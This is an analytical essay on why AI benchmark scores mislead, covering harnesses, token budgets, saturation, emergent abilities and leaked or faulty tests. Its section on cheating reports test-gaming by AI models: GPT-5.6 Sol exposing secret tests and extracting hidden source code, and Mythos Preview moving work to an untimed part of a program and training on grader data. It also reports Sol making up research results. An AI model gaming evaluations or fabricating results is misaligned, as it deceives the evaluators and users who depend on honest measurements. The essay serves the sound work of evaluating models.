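Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. That is still a very large gain of about 55 points, compared with the 92 points suggested by the original comparison.

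ARC Prize had good reason to keep custom harnesses off its main leaderboard, because people can build their own solutions into a harness. In tests reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another that the harness's builders had not prepared for. This objection seems much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because its memory features are not specific to any game.

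Anthropic's own tests show how a change of harness can make two models hard to compare. One task is to make a kernel, a small piece of performance-critical code, run as fast as possible. With the standard harness, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up, less than the 252-fold speed-up of the older Opus 4.5. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one with 40 hours, so Opus 4.6 fell short of the eight-hour mark with the standard harness but passed the 40-hour mark with the experimental one.

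Mythos Preview then reached 399 times with the standard harness. This is twice Opus 4.6's score under the same conditions, but slightly less than Opus 4.6 had managed with a better, experimental harness. A customer who had access to that harness all along might have noticed little improvement on this task.

Mistakes in the test setup can also distort results. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered a bug in its test software that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, even if they could handle a million. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the context is the text a model can use at once.) The company re-ran the tests for Opus 4.6 and updated the scores, but its earlier conclusions didn't change. If nobody had noticed the bug, any points it took off the older model's scores would have looked like progress in the newer one.

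### More attempts and bigger budgets

A model that solves a task one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Testers can therefore raise a score considerably by allowing more attempts. Whether the higher score means anything depends on how the user would pick out the right answer.

McFadyen and colleagues let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic submit answers up to 999 times in each run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, further submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not. Both figures count a run as solved if any answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks. Repeated tries therefore fully benefit users who can check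 each answer, such as a programmer running tests, but not a patient with a medical question.

A majority vote needs no such check, because it takes the most common of the model's answers. Kojima and colleagues report that PaLM 540B scored 12.5% on GSM8K with a plain question, 43.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and 70.1% with a majority vote over many reasoned answers.

The token budget caps how much text the model may process in one attempt, including its reasoning and the results from its tools. With the security company Irregular, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An average run at the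 full budget cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so the expense comes mainly from running many tasks many times.

A cap on tokens limits models most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. No model could finish AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

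The token budget has a large effect on measured time horizons. For leading models on AISI's hacking tasks, the 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI elsewhere gives the longest task in this set as 12 hours, but the horizon clearly increased. Newer models also gain more from the extra tokens, so a low token limit can hide part of a capability jump.

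AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap for its regular series. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, this keeps results comparable, and without the cap the models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The cap is sensible for comparing releases, but it makes the published horizon a poor guide to what the newest model can do with a larger budget.

Bigger token budgets don't help on every test. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, scores for all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, each rose by about 12 points with much larger budgets, though the gains varied widely between models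 and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

### Does further training draw out abilities or create them?

Testers with enough access can also train the model further. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training on human demonstrations and preferences, improved instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but brought no improvement on many other language benchmarks. It cost about 0.3% as much as the original training. That low cost suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model already had the ability.

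In 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether that inference holds. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a weaker one something it would never have produced by itself, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, may only make an existing behaviour more common. The paper rejects the common view that training on demonstrations draws out what is already there, because the model only imitates, while reinforcement learning discovers new abilities.

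One proposed way to tell whether training elicited a capability or created it is to ask what the model could practically have produced beforehand, given a realistic number of samples and amount of search. The behaviours it could have produced are called its accessible support. Training that makes behaviours within this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation.

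Their mathematics shows why drawing out an existing ability can look like creating a new one. Much reinforcement learning applies a penalty, of strength β, when the model moves away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds of one answer over another after training are the old odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. Suppose a correct answer starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against a wrong one, and d is 1. If β is 0.2, the multiplier is about 148 and the correct answer appears about 13% of the time. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and it appears 96% of the time. A tester who took one sample before training and one after might think the model had learned something new, although it already gave the correct answer about once in a thousand tries.

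But the boundary depends on the sampling budget. An answer that appears once in 1,000 samples is out of reach for a tester who takes ten and within reach for one who takes 10,000. Li and Liu accept this, and treat accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct way to measure it. So researchers are unlikely to settle the argument in general, but they can still settle it for a particular task by sampling the original model many times.

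Users may not care about the answer, since a model whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 96% is far more useful either way. It matters more to people deciding on safeguards, because if a dangerous ability is already present but rare, someone else may be able to make it reliable with a little cheap training.

### Can anyone refute "it could do better if asked properly"?

Whenever a model fails a test, someone can claim that a better prompt would have worked. More failed attempts cannot disprove this, because there is always another prompt to try. If testers had to accept the claim every time, they could never conclude that a model lacked an ability.

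Testers can't prove that a model is unable to do a task, but they can make a narrower claim that is easy to check, such as "This model solves fewer than 10% of these tasks with this harness, five attempts and 50 million tokens each." Anyone who disagrees can run the test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish the full protocol, give old and new models the same budgets, and report how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising at the budget limit, it is only a minimum for what the model can do. If it has levelled off, more tokens alone probably won't help, though a different harness still might.

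Testers should also state how hard they tried. If one person fails to get a model to do a task after an afternoon of work, that is weak evidence that the model can't do it, as Wei and colleagues' list-reversing task showed. If several skilled teams have each spent weeks on a task without success, the model may still have a hidden ability, but anyone who believes it does should provide a prompt that demonstrates it.

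How much effort testers should put in depends on whose use of the model they are assessing, and a sensible standard is what a motivated user would put in. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that tests with large budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve, and tests with small budgets indicate what people with less money could. Irregular expresses this effort in money as cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, if twenty attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, the cost per success is $50, which many people would pay.

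This still leaves out techniques that nobody has invented yet. For dangerous abilities, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which safeguards begin at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. As a result, some safeguards will begin before anyone needs them.

Testers can also go too far in pursuing a high score. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running a test with small changes to the prompt, harness or budget until the score peaks. They were discussing figures that OpenAI had revised around Astra's launch, including the ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.9% on the public page.

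ARC Prize's results for the Provider Adapter include both numbers, the lower at maximum effort and the higher at the "high" setting. The change may therefore just reflect choosing the better run, and it raised the score only slightly. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting, so reporting only the best run there could be very misleading. A peak score is fair evidence that a model can do something, but people who want to know how it will perform in ordinary use also need its scores at the other settings.

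## When scores mislead: ceilings, all-or-nothing marking, leaked answers and cheating

Even when testers draw out a model's best performance, its score can mislead. Scores don't rise in proportion to ability, so a real jump can look tiny and steady progress can look like a jump. A score can also be wrong because the marking was faulty, the answers had leaked into the training data, or the model cheated.

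### How ability turns into a score

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve that starts flat, becomes steep and then flattens again. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the curve with a short formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The steepness, a, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a is large, and a small improvement in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

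If a is 1, a model that improves from half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty to half a unit above it goes from 38% to 62%. The same one-unit improvement takes a model that starts three units above the difficulty only from 95% to 98%. Scores also change little at the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better.

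A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Adding questions helps, but by the formula above, testers need about five times as many to measure ability as precisely at a score of 95% as at 50%.

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much the choice of benchmark matters. MMMLU is a general knowledge exam in 14 languages, and USAMO is a mathematics olympiad for American school students.

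| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) | Gain in points | Gain in units of ability, if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 91.1 | 92.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.3 | 94.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 93.9 | 13.1 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4 | 77.8 | 24.4 | 1.1 |
| USAMO 2026 | 42.3 | 97.6 | 55.3 | 4.0 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds of success improved. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds went from about 4 to 1 to about 15 to 1. The gain on SWE-bench Pro is nearly twice the gain on Verified in percentage points, but slightly smaller in units of ability. These units are only roughly comparable across benchmarks, because success rises with ability more steeply on some than on others, and a few faulty questions can change them a lot when scores are near 100%. Still, someone who had seen only the MMMLU scores would have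 taken Mythos Preview for a routine update.

Scores in the middle of the curve are misleading in the opposite direction. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is about 2.6 units if a is 1. If models improved by another 2.6 units in the next eight months, the score would reach about 98%. The gain would shrink from 57 points to 18, and some people would conclude that progress had slowed.

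A model may still improve on a nearly saturated benchmark by using fewer tokens to reach a similar score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. Anthropic considered this benchmark close to saturation, but Mythos Preview used about 226,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6.

Saturation is a particular problem for tests meant to rule out an ability. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could hardly be speeding up AI research. Its recent models pass nearly all of them, so the company says the set no longer provides evidence either way. It has stopped reporting results for tasks with a maximum score, but still reports those without one, such as making a program run as fast as possible, because they can still show that a new model is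 better than the last.

The maximum score is not always 100%. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can make scores level off below that. (The minimum isn't always zero, since guessing gets 25% on questions with four options.) Time limits can also hold scores down. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands, stops each task after a fixed time, which penalises models that think for longer or run on slower computers. When Anthropic raised the limits to four hours and used a corrected version of the tasks, Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Anthropic made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much of either gain came from the extra time.

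### All-or-nothing marking

Many tasks count as solved only if every part is right. Suppose an answer needs L steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^L.

| Chance of getting each step right (p) | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 11% | almost 0% |
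| 0.90 | 66% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% | 61% |

On a ten-step task, raising a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 95% lifts its success rate from 11% to 60%. Marking only the final answer shows a gain of 49 points, while marking each step shows a gain of 15. On longer tasks, the sudden rise comes at a higher accuracy per step. At 95%, a model completes most ten-step tasks but hardly any 50-step ones, and at 99% it completes most of those too.

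The effect is more striking when there are few models to compare. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that a few widely spaced points on a curve like p^L look like a sudden change, even though the curve is smooth. Developers used to make each new model many times larger than the last, so researchers had few points to plot.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether large language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote that training loss falls predictably, but specific abilities may appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with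 fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, a little better than guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a particular day's. The loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, and any single task is a tiny part of it. That explains how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear abruptly, but not why a given ability appears when it does.

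*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. One of its examples is the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3's design might be the reason, and proposed training a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance. The test was one of those on which nostalgebraist had expected scores to stay flat.

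Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their argument, that marking only the final answer could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. They checked six of the tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers fell steadily even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought marking was at best part of the explanation, since sudden improvements also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer.

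In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo put the objection more forcefully and suggested that emergent abilities might be a mirage. They argued that all-or-nothing marking produces the sudden rise, and that the same models improve smoothly when scored with partial credit. When they replotted many of the published results this way, most of the jumps disappeared. They allowed that some sudden changes might be real, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

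All-or-nothing marking can explain much of the jump in GPT-3's addition scores. Suppose each answer has four digits and the model gets each digit right independently. Whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to per-digit scores of 32%, 53% and 95%, which is a fairly steady rise.

Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to attribute to all-or-nothing marking. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at many points during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Besides accuracy, they used two measures that can change gradually: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), then averages over all questions.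 A model that gives 25% to each of four options gets 0.75, and a perfect model gets 0. All three measures stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. So on at least these two exams, the marking did not cause the sudden change.

Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that appears only in models whose loss is below some threshold. This definition is better because a small model trained for long enough can reach the same loss as a larger one. But it doesn't help forecasters much with new abilities, since they only learn the threshold once a model has crossed it.

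More recent work mostly takes a middle position. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but not all of them. Some of the remaining evidence comes from training the same model several times with different random starting points, which can produce two distinct groups of runs, those that acquire the ability and those that don't. A jump between two model sizes may then partly reflect which run the developer happened to get. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports abrupt changes inside small models even on continuous measures, although it's unclear how far this applies to the largest models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls emergent abilities some of the most interesting phenomena in scaling, but says that their suddenness is still contested.

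A common reply to the mirage argument is that users need the whole answer. Someone who asks for an invoice total has no use for three correct digits out of four, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A model that goes from 11% to 60% on complete answers has become far more useful, even if its accuracy on each step improved smoothly.

This is true, but Schaeffer and his co-authors didn't deny it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) stresses that they had no objection to all-or-nothing marking itself, only to the claim that nobody could have predicted the abilities. They seem largely right about this for tasks with long answers, but less so for multiple-choice exams. A developer who measures how well its smaller models do each step of a task may well predict a jump that surprises outsiders, who learn only whether each answer passed.

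### Where the formula breaks down

The p^L calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that success on one step is independent of success on the others, but neither assumption is usually true.

Steps often differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets nine steps right 99.9% of the time and the tenth only half the time. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, which would suggest a success rate of about 59% on the whole task, but the real rate is just under 50%. Making the easy steps more reliable would barely raise it, whereas a new model that did the hard step as reliably as the others would succeed 99% of the time. This sudden improvement would be real, because the new model could reliably do a step that the old one failed half the time.

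Mistakes also tend to cluster in the same answers. A model might misread one question in five and get every step of it wrong, but get every step right on the rest. It would then score 80% both per step and on whole answers, whereas the formula would predict 11% on whole answers, so all-or-nothing marking would not exaggerate this model's progress.

Models that can check their own work complicate the calculation further. If a model gets 80% of its steps right at first and then finds and repairs half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 90%, and its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 11% to 35%. A new model might jump ahead because it is better at noticing errors, even if it makes just as many. The formula is still a good reason not to read too much into a sudden rise, but working backwards from a final score to the accuracy of each step, as I did for GPT-3's digits above,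 requires some evidence about the steps themselves.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers: SWE-bench

Faulty tests distort scores more under all-or-nothing marking. On SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a description of a software fault and its repair must pass every hidden test, so a single faulty test can cause a correct solution to fail.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, in 2024 by having engineers filter an older, less reliable set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company gave up on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

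They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details missing from the task description. For example, one test only worked if the solution contained a function called "get_annotation", a name the model was never given. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

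OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set, and the unaudited tasks may include more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, which it called relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

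Faulty tasks matter more as models improve, so a benchmark that is good enough to compare weak models can be nearly useless for comparing strong ones. If no model could solve any of those 82 tasks, they would account for about a third of the failures of a model that scored 50%, but 86% of the failures of one that scored 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that the answers had leaked. The tasks come from public software projects, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorised material. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID number.

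Leaked answers can help a model pass an unfair test. If it has memorised the original repair, it can supply the function name the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software. Near the top of the scale, extra points may therefore come mainly from memorisation.

This makes Mythos Preview's 93.9% look suspicious. The model failed only about 30 tasks on average, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. It may have remembered some answers or guessed the hidden requirements, or some of those tasks may have been fairer than the engineers thought.

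Anthropic checked for memorised answers by having a Claude model compare every solution with the original repair and estimate the probability that the solution was copied. It then removed suspicious tasks and recalculated the scores at many different cut-offs. At the main cut-off, which removed 8–15% of the tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13 points, so leaks probably explain only a small part of it.

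Anthropic has an interest in this result, and its method detects copied code more reliably than it detects a vague memory of what a test requires. Anthropic admits that the pattern is consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks. But Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 at every cut-off, and Anthropic reports similar gains on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data. It seems reasonable to accept that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at this kind of work, but to doubt that it could solve 94% of the tasks without relying on memorised answers.

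Even without cheating, passing the tests may mean less than it seems to. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench reviewed solutions that had passed the automatic tests. They would have rejected many of them. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

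Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, which helps explain how models could reach 80.3% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks. OpenAI is not neutral, since Mythos Preview had beaten its GPT-5.4 by 20 points on SWE-bench Pro. But OpenAI was just as critical of SWE-bench Verified, which it had made itself, and anyone can inspect the public tasks.

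### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath's questions are original and mostly unpublished, which makes leaks much less likely, but many of the questions or official answers were wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, the figure rose to 42%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

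Errors like these reduce the scores of strong models most. Suppose 42% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model gets no credit on those questions. A model that can solve 20% of the problems then scores about 12%, and one that can solve 90% scores about 52%. The weaker model loses about 8 points and the stronger one about 38, so the true gap of 70 points shrinks to about 40.

The corrected results partly fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of the Mythos model, led with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. Anyone who compared those figures with an older model's score on the uncorrected benchmark would mistake part of the correction's effect for progress.

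OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. That is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's own scores, but it can't explain why an Anthropic model was in the lead.

### Cheating: METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules of the test. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test software or uses a method the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed what was in the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

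METR couldn't produce a reliable time horizon because the result depended so heavily on how it treated the cheating runs. METR usually counts cheating as failure, and doing so here gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. That is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

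Each approach has a weakness. The usual rule, counting cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the remaining runs may be unrepresentative if the model tended to cheat on the tasks it found hardest.

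For most readers, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures, provided they treat it as a cautious estimate. It indicates how long a task the model would complete properly under METR's conditions, and METR uses the same rule for other models. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a tester who stated the rules more firmly might get a higher figure from the same model.

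METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a sensible guess, but the trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it. Without a sound measurement of its own, METR was poorly placed to detect a jump.

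According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model sometimes cheated and made up research results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview also cheated. When Anthropic asked it to speed up the training of a language model, it moved the work to an untimed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic left the affected runs out of its results and had people check the highest scores.

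### Checks to make before trusting a launch score

A reader can make most of these checks on the day of release, using the system card and the benchmark's own website.

The first thing to check is how much room for improvement the benchmark had left. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol with a record 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0%. The previous version had 89 tasks, so on a set of that size the difference would be less than one task. When the older model already scores around 90%, it is better to look for a harder benchmark, an open-ended score such as speed, or a fall in the cost of each success.

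To compare two models' scores, researchers also need to check that both took the same test. The version of the benchmark matters, as FrontierMath showed, and so do the settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the configuration. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noticed that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two very different scores, one of 10% or less and the other of 25% or more. Epoch AI's test of o3-mini at high effort gave 11%. People who remembered only the higher figures had a very different idea of the models' abilities.

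If a task has many steps, it helps to know how the developer marked it. A sudden rise in fully correct answers is worth reporting, but to judge whether the rise will continue, a reader needs the accuracy of each step, or at least scores on tasks of several lengths.

Leaks are harder to check from outside, so much depends on what the developer did to look for them. The best evidence comes from questions that did not exist when the model was trained. The 2026 USAMO took place after Anthropic had finished collecting Mythos Preview's training data, so the rise from 42.3% to 97.6% is difficult to attribute to memory. Rewriting old questions also works. Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a benchmark about reading scientific charts. It altered 100 of the questions so that the answers changed, and Mythos Preview scored slightly higher on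 the new versions. For BrowseComp, Anthropic tested the model without tools or time to reason, to see what it could answer from memory. The model got 24% right, but some of those answers involved deduction, and Anthropic thought 15% was a better upper limit for memorised answers. Anthropic left out the score for MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, because it found many of the images in the training data and had no good way to measure the effect.

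Scores can also depend on who does the marking. Three AI models marked the USAMO proofs, two of them Anthropic's own. The third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found nothing wrong with 58 of the 60 solutions, which is reassuring. On two other benchmarks, Anthropic found that its old marking model sometimes produced badly formatted verdicts, which had lowered the scores. It switched to a newer marking model and marked the older models again to keep the comparison fair.

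For any test in which the model can run code or search the web, the system card should give the number of runs with suspected cheating and explain how the developer counted them. If a conclusion changes when those runs are counted as failures, the score can't support it. Testers can also prevent some cheating. Epoch AI, for example, runs SWE-bench Verified without internet access and deletes the later history of each software project, so that a model can't look up how people fixed the bug.

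## Measuring the model against the earlier trend

A new flagship model nearly always beats the last one, because the trend is upward. Before researchers can call a gain a capability jump, they have to estimate how much of it was to be expected from the trend. That estimate depends heavily on which earlier models they use to define the trend.

### Counting a jump in years

Written as a formula, the measure that AI Impacts uses for a jump is:

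discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier rate − years since the last value

In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention then raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, progress that only returns a measure to its earlier trend does not count as a discontinuity. If nothing happens for a century and then the century's expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

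The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen the earlier rate, but that choice can change the result greatly. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts judged by eye whether each past trend was straight or exponential and where it began, then took the average rate between its first and last points. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, which steepens faster.

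AI Impacts took two precautions against reading too much into one data point. It called a discontinuity "robust" only if the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend. It also kept the old rate of progress after a single discontinuity, and started a new, faster trend only after two in a row.

Famous advances often fail this test. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain discontinuities, and in 20 of them found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom, did not produce a jump that large, and neither did any chess program between 1984 and 2018. But only two years of competition results preceded AlexNet, and either field could have had smaller jumps.

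### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Measuring a trend requires comparable scores over several years, but leading models saturate most benchmarks sooner than that. Ho and colleagues addressed this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Suppose models A and B both took a medium-hard benchmark, but only B took a very hard one. Ability is related to score by an S-shaped curve with a steepness of 1. On this curve, A's score of 73% on the medium-hard benchmark means its ability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty. B's score of 88% means its ability is two units above, so B is one unit better than A. If B scores 50% on the very hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty equals B's ability. A is one unit below that, so it should score about 27%.

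Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used a program to find the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that minimised the sum of squared errors between the predicted and real scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The scores determine only the distances between models. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted results unchanged, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how big a point is. It does this by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's time horizons, which gives a rough idea of what a point represents. Converted to Epoch AI's scale, their result implies that the time horizon doubles about every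 4.5 points.

The calculation doesn't use release dates. Even so, the best scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against time, which makes a departure from the trend easier to see.

Epoch AI produces error bars by recalculating the index 500 times on resampled data. The published interval for each model covers 90% of the likely values. For GPT-4 it runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and for OpenAI's o1-preview from 132.2 to 139.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixed their scores. A wide interval means the score depends a lot on which results are in the data. Two models' intervals can overlap even when one is clearly better, because a change in a benchmark's estimated difficulty tends to move both scores together.

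These error bars don't cover mistakes that affect all the data, such as leaked answers or a choice of benchmarks that favours some skills. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also found that Anthropic's models tended to do better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. An index with more coding tests would therefore rank Anthropic's models higher. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index.

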